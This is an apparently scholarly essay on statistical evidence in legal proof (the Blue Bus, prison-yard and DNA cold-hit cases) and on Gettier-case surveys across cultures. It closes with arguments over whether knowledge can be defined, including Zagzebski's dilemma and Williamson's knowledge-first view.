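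In the philosophers' version, a bus has caused harm in an area where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare this with a case in which an eyewitness, who is right in about 70% of such identifications, says the bus belonged to Blue Bus. Courts will accept her testimony but typically not the market share, although the risk of error is the same. Martin Smith raises the company's share to 90%. Most people still prefer the eyewitness, though they would hesitate to call her 90% reliable.

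People make the same distinction outside court. Enoch and colleagues compare someone who has a one-in-a-million lottery ticket and relies only on the odds with someone who has a ticket in a smaller lottery and reads the winning numbers in a newspaper. Only the newspaper reader seems to know that she has lost, even if the chance that her ticket won and the paper made a mistake is also one in a million.

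### A causal link to the act

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs *individualised* evidence, which must have an appropriate causal connection with the particular fact in dispute. If a witness sees one of Blue Bus's buses hit a car and testifies to it, the accident helps explain her testimony. The accident doesn't explain the company's market share, which would be the same if another firm's bus had hit the car.

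The other two cases are harder for Thomson. If the man at the rodeo climbed the fence, he helped make the spectators outnumber the fees paid. Each killer in the yard also helped cause what the distant witness saw. So if these defendants are guilty, their acts are among the causes of the evidence against them. Thomson can reply that the evidence must be connected with *this* man's act in a way that distinguishes him from the others. That sounds right, but it relies on the idea of evidence about a particular person, which the causal connection was supposed to explain.

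### What would the court have found otherwise?

Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether the finding is sensitive, meaning that the court would probably not have made it if it were false. If the bus had belonged to another firm, the eyewitness would probably not have blamed Blue Bus, and the court would not have held the company liable. Blue Bus's market share would have been the same whoever owned the bus, so a court that relied on it would have reached the same finding.

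Smith gives counterexamples to the claim that courts should rely only on sensitive evidence and to the claim that sensitive evidence is always enough. Suppose the eyewitness has a secret grudge and would have blamed Blue Bus whatever she saw, though this time she did see one of its buses. Her testimony is not sensitive, but a court that knows nothing of the grudge may properly rely on it. In the second case, 100 people, including Joe, carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Joe stole his television on impulse when he noticed the looting, and would otherwise have gone home without one. If he had not stolen it, nobody would have caught him carrying a television, so the evidence against him is sensitive, but a court should not convict him on it.

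Enoch and colleagues anticipated the first kind of case and replied that good eyewitness evidence is sensitive, whereas even good statistical evidence is not. The example of Joe counts against this reply and also shows why jurors could not use sensitivity as a test. The evidence may be sensitive if Joe is one of the 99 thieves, but it isn't if he is the one honest customer. The jurors would therefore have to decide whether he was guilty before they could tell whether the evidence was good enough to convict him.

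### Accuracy and incentives

Enoch and colleagues do not offer sensitivity as a test for jurors, and they don't think that the law should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children to live under. The courts in System A convict only when they know, or think they know, that the defendant is guilty. Those in System B have no such rule but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think it would be a kind of fetishism to choose System A, and they returned to this theme in 2021 in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*

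System B is plainly better, but the prison yard does not present a choice between these systems. A court that refuses to convict on statistics alone convicts fewer innocent people because it convicts fewer people overall, and so it also convicts fewer of the guilty. Convicting all 25 prisoners would produce one mistake, while acquitting them all would produce 24. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes should therefore convict, and so should anyone who takes literally William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Most people's reluctance to convict therefore needs some justification besides accuracy.

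Enoch and colleagues find one in how verdicts affect what people do before they reach a court. They borrow the idea from Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why courts restrict evidence of bad character. A man deciding whether to commit a robbery cannot change his past, so evidence about it will count against him whether or not he commits the robbery.

Suppose John is outside a stadium where 98% of the spectators have climbed the fence. A ticket costs $20, the fine for entering without one is $200, and he will have no way to prove that he paid. If the court convicts on the percentage alone, he will lose $220 if he buys a ticket and only $200 if he climbs the fence. He has a reason to obey the law only if the court would not convict him if he bought a ticket. If he climbs the fence and is convicted, the same condition is that the court would not have convicted him if he had bought a ticket,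 which is what sensitivity requires.

The argument also applies to the prison yard, since a prisoner who sees the others attack the guard would gain little by going to the shed. But if courts always blamed the largest bus company for accidents involving an unidentified bus, the smaller companies would have less reason to train their drivers, and Enoch and colleagues leave open how such effects balance out. They also concede that the argument seems to apply to evidence of motive. A man who stands to inherit his uncle's money has a motive for murder whether or not he commits it, yet courts readily hear such evidence. So incentives can explain only part of why courts treat statistics differently.

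### Proof as knowledge

Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. On her account, a criminal jury must know that the defendant is guilty, while a civil jury need only know that he is *probably* liable. This gives the right result in the prison yard case, because no juror knows that any particular prisoner took part.

The rodeo case looks harder, because the jurors seem to know from the numbers that the man probably did not pay. Moss's answer relies on a moral rule: we should often keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a statistical generalisation. Jurors who do this cannot rule out that he paid, so on her view they do not know even that he is probably liable. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account depends on this rule and should be rejected because of it. It is also unclear why jurors would owe the same consideration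 to a bus company.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo has a more practical objection. The preponderance standard is meant to divide the risk of error about equally between the two sides. Pardo (2026) points out in *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof* that a jury may reasonably find the claimant's story better than the defendant's without knowing how probable it is. Under Moss's rule, the claimant would then lose. In *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, Georgi Gardiner proposes that a claimant must produce evidence against the relevant ways the claim could be false. This explains what is missing in the Blue Bus case, where the market share does nothing to rule out another firm's bus. But Pardo similarly objects that civil claimants only have to offer the better explanation, not rule out the alternatives.

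Lackey argues in *Norms of criminal conviction* that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proper vote to convict. A juror can vote properly even if the verdict turns out to be false, and even if she does not believe that the defendant is guilty. The rules that exclude evidence show why knowledge is not sufficient. Suppose a juror knows that the defendant is guilty only because she read a diary that the judge told the jury to ignore. She should not convict him if the rest of the evidence is weak.

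Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don’t Believe to Be Guilty?*, also doubts that conviction requires knowledge and finds a requirement of justified belief more plausible. Careful jurors who convict an innocent man are not at fault under this standard. Whether it permits convicting one of Nesson's prisoners depends on whether a 96% probability of guilt is enough to justify believing him guilty.

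### Making innocence abnormal

Smith thinks no probability short of certainty is enough, because justification requires what he calls *normic support*. Evidence normically supports a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If the eyewitness says the bus belonged to Blue Bus and it didn't, there must be some explanation. Perhaps she lied, or had a hallucination, or another firm had painted the Blue Bus logo on its bus. But if 90% of the buses belong to Blue Bus and the one in the accident did not, there is nothing to explain, because it was one of the other 10%. The same goes for the spectator who paid and the prisoner who hid in the shed.

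Jurors can apply this test without first deciding who is guilty. Smith also suggests that a witness with an obvious interest in lying may provide no normic support until something removes that reason for doubt. The litigants who addressed an Athenian jury would be witnesses of this kind, but the test allows a jury to convict on the word of a neighbour with no stake in the case.

Smith treats normic support as necessary but not sufficient for a guilty verdict, and suggests also keeping a probability threshold. This is because an eyewitness can go wrong in so many ways that a mistake may be quite likely, even though any particular mistake would need explaining. A more serious problem is why the law should care whether an error would need explaining. Enoch and colleagues point out that a wrongful conviction is just as bad for the innocent person either way. Smith admits that he has not shown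 how normic support serves the purposes of a legal system.

### The cold hit

DNA evidence is a hard case for all these accounts. In a *cold hit*, the police search a database for DNA found at a crime scene and match it to someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. American courts have convicted people on little or no other evidence, although some such prosecutions have ended in acquittal or a successful appeal.

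The strength of a cold hit depends on how rare the DNA profile is and how many people could have committed the crime. Suppose there are 5 million possible culprits and one person in a million has the profile. About five innocent people would then share the culprit's profile. If the database covers only a small part of the population and there is no other evidence, the person it identifies has about a one in six chance of being the source of the sample. If one person in a billion has the profile, the chance rises to about 99.5%. That is also the chance that a given prisoner is guilty in a yard of 200 where only one is innocent. Anyone who would convict on the DNA match but not convict the prisoner has to explain the difference.

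Enoch and colleagues say the DNA evidence is sensitive, because if the man had not committed the crime, the police would very probably not have found his DNA there. It also preserves his incentive to obey the law, since he can rarely foresee whether DNA matching his will be found at the scene. These two features explain why courts accept DNA evidence more readily than other statistical evidence. As in Joe's case, though, the jurors can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive without deciding whether the man is guilty.

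Smith's test rules out convictions based on a cold hit alone, because an innocent man's profile may match by chance. Di Bello, in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support*, argues that if DNA fails for this reason, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass. An eyewitness, for example, may pick out an innocent man because he happens to look like the robber. Her testimony passes Smith's test only if a chance resemblance between two faces counts as an explanation of her mistake, and then it is hard to see why a chance resemblance between two DNA profiles should not count as well.

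### Comparing the parties' explanations

Pardo denies that there is a paradox, because it arises only if the 70% market share measures the strength of the evidence and the civil standard is a threshold of 50%. He rejects both assumptions. He and Ronald Allen argue that jurors compare the two sides' explanations. A civil claimant must have the better explanation, while a criminal defendant can raise a reasonable doubt with a merely plausible one. Pardo thinks the Blue Bus case includes too little detail for anyone to decide it. He adds that American law draws no general line between statistical and other evidence. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), for instance, the US Supreme Court let workers use a group average to prove their individual claims.

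This account handles the prison yard well, since any prisoner can plausibly say he was the one in the shed, but it does not solve the rodeo case. One side says the man paid, the other says he climbed the fence, and only the count favours either explanation. If 501 against 499 makes the organisers' explanation better, the man loses and the puzzle remains. If it doesn't, Pardo needs to explain why numbers that bear on the question should make no difference.

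### The guilty man and the planted cocaine

A verdict can be correct by luck even when the evidence looks strong. Suppose the police plant cocaine in a man's car and a jury convicts him of possessing cocaine. He did in fact have other cocaine at the time, but nobody ever found it. Pardo thinks this verdict is defective because the evidence has no proper connection with the fact that makes the verdict true. He had already compared such verdicts with Gettier cases in *The Gettier Problem and Legal Proof* (2010).

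Ho objects that the verdict is false, because the man was on trial for possessing the drugs that the police said they had found, and those were not his. Similarly, if the police frame a man for one murder, a guilty verdict is false even if he secretly committed another. Pardo replies that an American murder charge names the victim, but a possession charge need only name the type of drug. The jury found that the man knowingly possessed cocaine, and he did. Ho's objection would still succeed wherever the charge covers only the particular drugs in the car.

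Ho also suggests that if a verdict turns out to be true by luck, we can be relieved at the outcome. But Pardo shows that American courts can set such verdicts aside. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), an appeal court must overturn a conviction that the trial evidence could not support, whether or not the defendant committed the crime. Under *Pennsylvania v. Reese* (1995), a defendant can get a new trial if evidence that looked sound proves defective, even when other evidence shows that he is guilty.

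These rules do not show that the law objects to luck as such. An innocent man framed by the police would need the same remedy, and a court should not decide whether a framed defendant is guilty until he has had a fair trial. Courts also have good reason to discourage the police from planting evidence. A more revealing case is one without misconduct, such as the jury that convicts Callias because honest neighbours mistook his brother for him. If their mistake came to light, Callias could fairly ask for a new trial, because the prosecution had never given a jury sound evidence against him. But he could not fairly ask to go free if the prosecution then proved with sound evidence that he took the money.

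### Hearsay and cross-examination

Socrates complained that the jurors had not seen the crime and that nobody had time to teach them what happened. Modern courts do more about the second problem than the first. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an ordinary witness may testify only about things she knows first-hand. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside the trial if a party offers them as evidence that they are true. So if a neighbour saw Callias take the money, she normally has to tell the court herself rather than have her brother repeat her story. The rule has many exceptions, including, as in Athens, some for witnesses who have died.

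These rules are meant to ensure that jurors hear about the crime from someone who witnessed it, and that the other side can question her. The jurors are still not eyewitnesses, so the rules would not satisfy someone who thinks only an eyewitness can know what happened.

Cross-examination can reveal whether a witness would have said the same thing whatever had happened. Pardo describes an eyewitness who would identify the person in any photograph as the criminal. Even if he is right, his evidence has little value because it could easily have been wrong, and a lawyer can expose this by showing him other photographs. In Smith's example, the witness to the bus accident admits under questioning that she is prone to colour hallucinations, and her testimony then loses its normic support. Questioning is much less likely to expose an honest witness who is confident but mistaken. A skilled lawyer can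 also make a truthful witness look unreliable, so cross-examination gives the orator another chance to mislead the jury.

None of these rules ensures that jurors rely on the good evidence they hear. When a convicted defendant argues that the evidence was too weak, an American appeal court asks whether a reasonable jury could have convicted on it, not what persuaded the actual jury. Turri's Miss Not, who convicts Mansour because of how he looks, could therefore help produce a verdict that survives appeal. Pardo similarly describes a juror who trusts a witness exactly as much as the evidence warrants, but only because of a racial stereotype. Pardo thinks this wrongs the witness even though the juror's estimate is accurate.

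Courts rarely discover such reasons, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar jurors from testifying about their deliberations to challenge a verdict. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), the Supreme Court made an exception for clear statements by a juror that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict. The exception does not cover a juror who says he voted to convict because the prosecutor spoke well.

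## Do people agree that accidentally true belief is not knowledge?

Most people agree that accidentally true belief is not knowledge in cases like Gettier's own, where someone relies on something false and happens to be right. They agree much less when nothing has misled the believer, as with the driver who sees a real barn among fake ones. Philosophers have tested nearly every theory of knowledge since Gettier against judgments about such cases, and for decades they relied mostly on their own judgments.

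### A Buick and a Pontiac

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave a story of this kind to students, mostly at Rutgers University. Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that somebody stole the Buick, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

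Of 66 Western students, 74% gave the philosophers' answer that he only believes it, but only 43% of 23 East Asian students and 39% of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent did. In a separate test on the street, 8 of 24 people who had never been to college said that a zoo visitor knows he is looking at a zebra and not a disguised mule, compared with 4 of 34 people who had been to college. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich concluded that philosophers who appeal to what "we" would say may only be describing their own culture.

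Later studies did not find these differences. Seyedsayamdost (2015), in *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, put the original stories to four new groups of people, two online and two in person, and found no significant differences between ethnic groups or social classes. FORRT's *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists another failed replication, by Kim and Yuan, from the same year. The original result was unreliable because in a group of 23, chance alone can easily move a percentage by 20 points in either direction. But small samples of other groups can't explain why more than a quarter of the Western students had also disagreed with Gettier.

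### The wrong Mary Jones

In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues surveyed 521 people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, each in their own language. In one story, Paul Jones's wife Mary is hours late home from work. He phones a hospital, hears that a Mary Jones has come in after a car crash, and rushes out to drive there. The patient is another woman with the same name, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. Paul is therefore right that his wife is in hospital.

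Participants answered two questions about whether Paul knew this. One was whether he knew it or not. The other was a choice between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows, but he doesn't actually know". The second question was included because people sometimes use "know" to describe how things seem to a character. A novelist might write that the hero "knew" he would die, even though he survives.

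Machery and colleagues analysed the answers of 245 people, after excluding those who had misunderstood a story or thought one of the characters' beliefs unjustified. On the question with the contrast, between 65% and 95% denied knowledge, depending on the country and the story, with no significant difference between countries. On the plain question, most of the Indian participants, who spoke Bengali, said that Paul knew. The researchers suspect that the Bengali verb *jáná* covers both knowing and something closer to believing.

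A larger study by the same group, Machery, Stich and colleagues' *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, used the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages and analysed 2,230 answers. On the question with the contrast, a clear majority denied that Paul knew at 23 of the 24 sites, including one where the participants were Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia. The exception was a sample of about 20 Bedouins in Israel, which is too small to show much.

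The plain question again produced more mixed results. In France, Italy, Lebanon and Iran, and among the Bedouins, clear majorities said that Paul *did* know. At most of the other sites there was no clear majority either way. It is debatable which question is better. In answering the plain one, some people may say that Paul knew when they mean only that he felt sure, while the other may suggest that his confidence is misplaced.

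The larger study also had no comparison story in which Paul's belief was true in the ordinary way, so we can't tell how many people would have denied him knowledge even without the luck. The four-country study included a comparison story about a man looking at a red table in a well-lit shop, and hardly anyone denied that he knew its colour. But seeing a table in front of you differs from Paul's situation in many ways besides luck.

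Men and women answered alike, but answers did vary with some other personal differences. Participants took a short test of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. The odds of denying that Paul knew were two to three times as high among people who solved all three puzzles as among those who solved none. Conscientious people, however, were *less* likely to deny that Paul knew, and it is hard to see why anyone's answer should depend on conscientiousness. This makes it harder to read the puzzle result as a sign that careful thought favours Gettier's verdict.

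### Genuine and apparent evidence

In 2012 Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman reported that people often say a character knows something in stories that philosophers would call Gettier cases. Suppose a man leaves his watch on a table and goes to shower. While he is away, a thief swaps it for an identical one. The man still believes that there is a watch on the table, and there is. In a case like this, people said the character had knowledge about as often as when nothing had been swapped.

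Starmans and Friedman explained this by the man's evidence, which was genuine because he really did see a watch on the table, and the situation changed only afterwards. They found that people are much less willing to grant knowledge when the evidence was only *apparent*, meaning that it was misleading from the start. This would be the case if the man had left a toy watch on the table, mistaking it for a real one, and the thief had swapped it for a real watch, making his belief true.

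Jennifer Nagel, Valerie San Juan and Raymond Mar disputed this in 2013. In their experiments, people denied knowledge much more often in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones, and a distinction between genuine and apparent evidence did not explain the answers. They first asked participants whether the character knew. Anyone who said yes then had to choose between "knows" and "feels like she knows but doesn't actually know". Starmans and Friedman objected, fairly, that this biases the results towards denying knowledge, because people who said yes could change their answer and people who said no could not. If 60% say yes at first and a third of them change their minds, the final figure is 40%. The studies by Machery and colleagues avoided this by asking everybody both questions.

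The dispute is still open. Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey report three experiments on the distinction in *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*. The results partly support it, but some do not fit an effect that is the same in the United States and India.

If Starmans and Friedman are right, many people's judgements are closer to Clark's ban on false grounds than to a ban on luck. The man with the stolen watch is lucky that the thief left a replacement, but he started from something true, and people seem to count that in his favour.

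### Squirrels, barns and diamonds

In 2015, John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw tested a story like the fake barns one. Darrel, an ecologist, correctly identifies a ground squirrel, without realising that the area is full of another species that looks almost exactly like it. People said that Darrel knew about as often as when the story left out the lookalikes. Turri and his colleagues concluded that a threat to the truth of a judgement makes no significant difference to whether people call it knowledge, if the threat fails. But the experiment had only 135 participants across three versions of the story, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

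Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. Student-led teams in 19 countries and territories collected 9,440 responses, of which the analysis kept 4,826, mostly because so many people got a factual question about a story wrong. Each participant read about Darrel's squirrel, about a driver called Gerald among fake barns, and about Emma, who picks the one real diamond from a tray of fakes. One story came in an ordinary version, one in the lucky version and one in a version where the character's belief was false, in random combinations. These are the shares who said that the character knew:

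| Story | Ordinary true belief | Lucky true belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71% | 60% | 23% |
| Gerald's barn | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| Emma's diamond | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| All three | 57% | 43% | 18% |

Luck made a difference in every story, but not a large one. Hall and colleagues say in their summary that people were 1.86 times more likely to grant knowledge in the ordinary versions, but that figure compares odds. In percentages, people granted knowledge 57% of the time in the ordinary versions and 43% in the lucky ones, which is only about a third more often.

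Buckwalter and Friedman replied that the old and new results were basically the same, since the original experiment had found a difference of similar size, though it was not statistically significant. They are right about the size, but the new study shows that the difference is real, contrary to the original paper's conclusion.

The choice of story mattered more than luck did. Far more people said that Darrel knew in the lucky version (60%) than that Emma knew in the ordinary one (35%). One likely reason is that Darrel is an expert, whereas every version of Emma's story mentions that she can't tell a diamond from a fake. In a similar diamond story that Turri and his colleagues had used, 90% said that the character knew in the ordinary version and 83% in the lucky one.

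Comparing Gerald with Paul Jones suggests that people treat fake-barn cases differently from Gettier's own. Half the participants said Gerald knew, while at most of the sites only 10% to 30% said Paul did when they could choose the contrasting answer. The comparison is rough, because the studies asked different people different questions. Still, philosophers are also divided over fake-barn cases. Sosa thinks the driver knows that he is looking at a barn and Pritchard thinks he doesn't, though they agree about Gettier's case of Smith and the Ford.

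About 90% of participants in Hall and colleagues' study called the characters' beliefs reasonable even when they were false, so most people accept Gettier's assumption that a belief can be justified without being true. The study also asked participants whether the characters were right through luck or ability. In the lucky versions, 66% of those who credited ability said that the character knew, compared with 31% of those who credited luck. Virtue epistemologists would expect this, but it doesn't show that people deny knowledge *because* they see luck. They may decide that Emma doesn't know and then describe her as lucky.

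The 18% who said the character knew something false are harder to explain, since they had all correctly answered that the squirrel, barn or diamond was not what the character thought it was. Some of them probably used "know" to mean "feel sure". If so, some of the people who said the character knew in the lucky versions probably used it that way too.

### Philosophers who reject the verdict

A few philosophers think that people in Gettier's cases do have knowledge, or at least that they might.

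Crispin Sartwell went furthest, arguing in the early 1990s that knowledge is merely true belief, the definition Socrates used the jury to refute. He starts from the idea that knowledge is the goal of inquiry. He thinks we want our beliefs to be justified because justified beliefs are more likely to be true. On his view, justification is therefore a means to the goal and not part of it, so the goal must be true belief alone. He adds that a lucky guesser usually doesn't believe his guess, and so doesn't know it.

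The jurors do believe their verdict, so Sartwell has to say that they know. A good reply draws on Edward Craig's proposal that we have the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable sources of information. Somebody who wants to find out who robbed the house can't choose whom to ask by checking whose belief is true, because she doesn't yet know the answer. She needs a reliable informant, and a juror who would have believed any orator isn't one, even if he happens to be right. Sartwell could reply that this explains only why we look for justification before we trust people. But even after we have found out for ourselves that the juror was right, we still say that he didn't know.

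Ordinary usage also counts strongly against Sartwell's view. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich asked students about a man who sometimes gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads. He is right about half the time when he has it. On one toss, the feeling leads him to believe the coin will land heads, and it does. Only 2 of 61 Western students said he knew it would, and none of the 8 East Asian students did.

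Stephen Hetherington makes a smaller claim, that people in Gettier cases, such as Smith, do know, but only barely. They could easily have failed to know, because their beliefs could easily have been false or unjustified. Hetherington thinks we confuse nearly failing to know with actually failing, which is like denying that a tightrope walker crossed because she almost fell.

This is a plausible account of the driver and the barns, where things could have gone wrong but didn't. It fits Gettier's own cases much less well. Smith has evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but Jones doesn't own one, and Smith's conclusion is true only because Brown is in Barcelona, which has nothing to do with that evidence. He is more like a walker who falls off the rope and lands on a cart that carries him across. The surveys suggest that many people see such a difference, since they are more willing to say that Gerald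 knows than that Paul does.

Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that a theory of knowledge could be correct even if it conflicts with nearly everybody's verdict on Gettier's cases. People once called whales fish, and they were wrong, because the best way of classifying animals puts whales with mammals. What a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on which distinctions in the world are simple and important enough to mark. The theory that knowledge is justified true belief is simple and gets most cases right, while the rival definitions have become very complicated, so perhaps we should keep it and reject the usual verdicts on Gettier's cases.

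Weatherson is right that a verdict about a case can be mistaken. But biologists reclassified whales because the new scheme explained a great deal, such as why whales have lungs and feed their young on milk. Justified true belief would need a comparable success, and it isn't clear that it has one. Philosophers can't agree on what justification is, so the idea may be less simple than it looks. It also leaves out a difference that Plato cared about in the *Meno*, that people who are right by luck often lose their belief as they learn more, as Smith would if he found out about the rented car, whereas people who know are less likely to.

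### What surveys can settle

Surveys can show that non-philosophers and people in different cultures share a verdict, and those using the hospital story show this fairly well. Surveys can also show which details of a story affect people's answers. This has been useful because the philosophers who wrote the stories had not always noticed that a character's expertise, or the order in which things went wrong, might matter.

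A difference between two groups' answers does not prove that they disagree about knowledge. Sosa, whom Machery and colleagues quote, pointed out that readers fill in details a story leaves out, and may do so differently. A reader of the Buick story might assume that Jill would only ever buy American cars. Bob would then have a better reason for his belief than it seems, and could hardly have been wrong. That reader could say that Bob knows, and Gettier could say that he doesn't, even if they agree about what knowledge is.

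People in 23 countries could agree that Paul does not know and still have different ideas of what knowledge is, so long as all of those ideas require more than justified true belief. Their agreement on this case also does not mean that other philosophical judgements are equally widespread. Machery and Stich argue in Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* that the research as a whole shows significant variation between groups.

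A majority can settle what people call knowledge, but not what knowledge *is*. The two are connected, because a theory that fitted almost nobody's use of "know" would be a theory of something else. But this gives philosophers more reason to worry about Paul's case than Gerald's. A theory that implies Paul knows his wife is in hospital conflicts with most people's considered answer almost everywhere. Whether a theory implies that Gerald knows or that he doesn't, about half of the people asked will agree with it.

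None of these experiments tests Socrates's premise that only an eyewitness can know who committed the robbery. Paul relies on a truthful hospital worker who is talking about another woman, so he resembles the jurors who convict Callias because honest neighbours mistook his brother for him. To test the premise, an experimenter would have to ask about jurors who believe a neighbour who actually saw Callias take the money.

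## Can knowledge be defined as true belief plus something more?

Knowledge probably can't be defined as true belief plus something more if a false belief could have the "something more" too. Zagzebski argues that any such definition will count some accidentally true beliefs as knowledge. A definition can avoid her argument by adding a condition that only true beliefs can meet, but the best-known conditions of that kind face other counterexamples. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, concludes that philosophers should stop trying to define knowledge as belief plus other conditions.

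### Zagzebski's dilemma

Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases leads to a dilemma:

1. Either a false belief can meet the added condition or it can't.
2. Suppose it can. Then the recipe can take a false belief that meets the condition and make it true by luck.
3. The belief now fits the definition, but it is not knowledge.
4. Suppose instead that a false belief can't meet the condition. Then the condition already guarantees truth, and the word "true" in the definition is redundant.

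The theories of knowledge since Gettier divide as follows:

| Condition added to true belief | Can a false belief meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Justification, or a reliable process | Yes | Good evidence and good methods sometimes mislead. |
| No false grounds | Yes | All of Dr Jones's evidence was true, but her diagnosis could still have been false. |
| Sensitivity | No | Anyone who holds a false belief does believe it when it is false. |
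| Safety | No | The actual situation is one of the close ones in which the belief must be true. |
| An adequate reason | No | Adequate reasons support only truths. |
| Aptness | No | An apt belief is true because of the believer's competence. |

Theories that forbid defeaters can fall on either side. Some truth would always undermine a false belief, so a theory that forbids every undermining truth guarantees that the belief is true. A weaker condition counts Dr Jones's diagnosis as knowledge, because she had no significant evidence against it within reach.

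Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit (2003), in *Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy*, show that defenders of very different theories chose conditions for knowledge that only true beliefs can meet, often to avoid Gettier cases. Zagzebski still offers a definition in *What is Knowledge?*, but it too includes such a condition. It requires that a belief arise from acts of intellectual virtue, in a sense that applies only to true beliefs.

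A definition of knowledge can acceptably include a condition that guarantees truth. Such a condition makes the word "true" redundant, but it doesn't make the definition circular, since Sosa can explain aptness without mentioning knowledge. A condition that guarantees truth isn't always enough for knowledge, as Temp's safe belief about the temperature shows.

### A gap in the argument

Step 3 assumes that the belief still meets the condition after it becomes true. This holds for justification, because the patient's new infection doesn't change Dr Jones's evidence. But it fails for the condition that Howard-Snyder and colleagues propose, which is that if the belief were true, it would not be *accidentally* true.

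Suppose a zookeeper has accidentally poisoned the zoo's only zebra and painted a mule to replace it. Visitors see the mule and believe that there is a zebra in front of them. If there had been one, it would probably have been the old zebra, still alive, or another the keeper had found, and the visitors would have been right in the ordinary way. Their false belief therefore meets the condition. But if we hide a real zebra behind the mule, their belief becomes accidentally true and no longer meets the condition.

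Trenton Merricks doubts that a condition on knowledge could work like this. Suppose Smith's false belief that Jones owns an Escort has everything knowledge requires except truth. Now suppose instead that Jones's aunt has just died far away and left him an Escort. Merricks asks how her death could take anything away from Smith's belief except its falsity. One answer is that the condition concerns how Smith's grounds are related to the facts. Distant events can change such relations; for example, a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies at sea, even if she hasn't heard about it.

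Zagzebski accepts that the condition excludes Gettier cases but objects that it is vague, negative and ad hoc. Howard-Snyder and colleagues reply that it is only a test that any theory of knowledge must pass. That is a fair reply, but they call a belief accidentally true when its grounds are not "properly related" to what makes it true, and they don't say which relations are proper. Zagzebski's argument therefore has a gap, but the condition that exposes it relies on an unexplained idea of accident, as Unger's definition did.

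### Must there be a remainder?

Everything that people know is true, and they probably believe it too. Philosophers have often inferred from this that knowledge must be true belief plus something more, an inference Williamson calls a fallacy. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing we can add to being coloured to get being red is being red itself. Similarly, all parents are ancestors, but we explain ancestors as parents, parents of parents, and so on, rather than explaining parents as ancestors plus something more.

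These examples show only that knowledge need not have a definition. Some things do have one, such as a square, which is a rectangle with equal sides. Williamson's main evidence that knowledge is more like red than like a square is that, since 1963, counterexamples have defeated one increasingly complicated definition after another. He adds that it would be odd for us to care so much about knowledge if it were as untidy as these definitions.

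In a reply to Williamson's *Knowledge First* (2014), Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew say that knowledge implies belief simply because it is a kind of belief, as cats are a kind of mammal. That may be right, but it doesn't give us a definition of knowledge as belief plus something else. Crimson is a kind of red, and we can't define it as red plus something else.

Williamson also argues that knowledge is not a combination of a condition inside the knower's head and a separate condition outside it. Magnus and Cohen (2003) set out the general form of this argument in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, and a jury can illustrate it. A baker and a potter both testify that Callias took the money, but only one of them saw him do it and the other is making it up. If a juror trusts only the baker, and the baker saw it, the juror knows that Callias took the money. The same is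 true if he trusts only the potter and the potter saw it. But if he trusts only the baker and the potter saw it, he doesn't know, even though his state of mind is the same as in the first case of knowledge and the outside facts are the same as in the second.

Magnus and Cohen reply that a definition can link the inner and outer conditions. For example, the condition "the juror trusts a witness, and *that* witness saw the theft" is false in the combined case, as it should be. Williamson's argument, like Zagzebski's, therefore works only against definitions whose parts can vary independently.

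### Starting from knowledge

Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, where a factive state is one that a person can have only towards a truth. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are more specific factive states. Both are ways of knowing, just as being red and being green are ways of being coloured. Believing *truly* that it is raining doesn't count as a factive mental state, because it combines a state of mind with a fact about the weather.

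He then explains belief through knowledge. To believe something is, roughly, to treat it as if one knew it, for example by relying on it in deciding what to do. In *Knowledge First* he also holds that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. Suppose there are ten equally likely stories about the robbery, and Callias is guilty in four of them. If a juror learns something that rules out five of the stories in which Callias is innocent, the probability of guilt on his evidence rises from 40% to 80%. If he only believes it, and it is false, it is not part of his evidence and can't raise the probability.

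Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, adds that we need knowledge, not just reasonable belief, to explain what it is to tell things apart. If two rods are exactly the same length, nobody can tell them apart by length. Someone may have good reason to believe that one is longer, but she has not told them apart, because that would mean *knowing* that their lengths differ.

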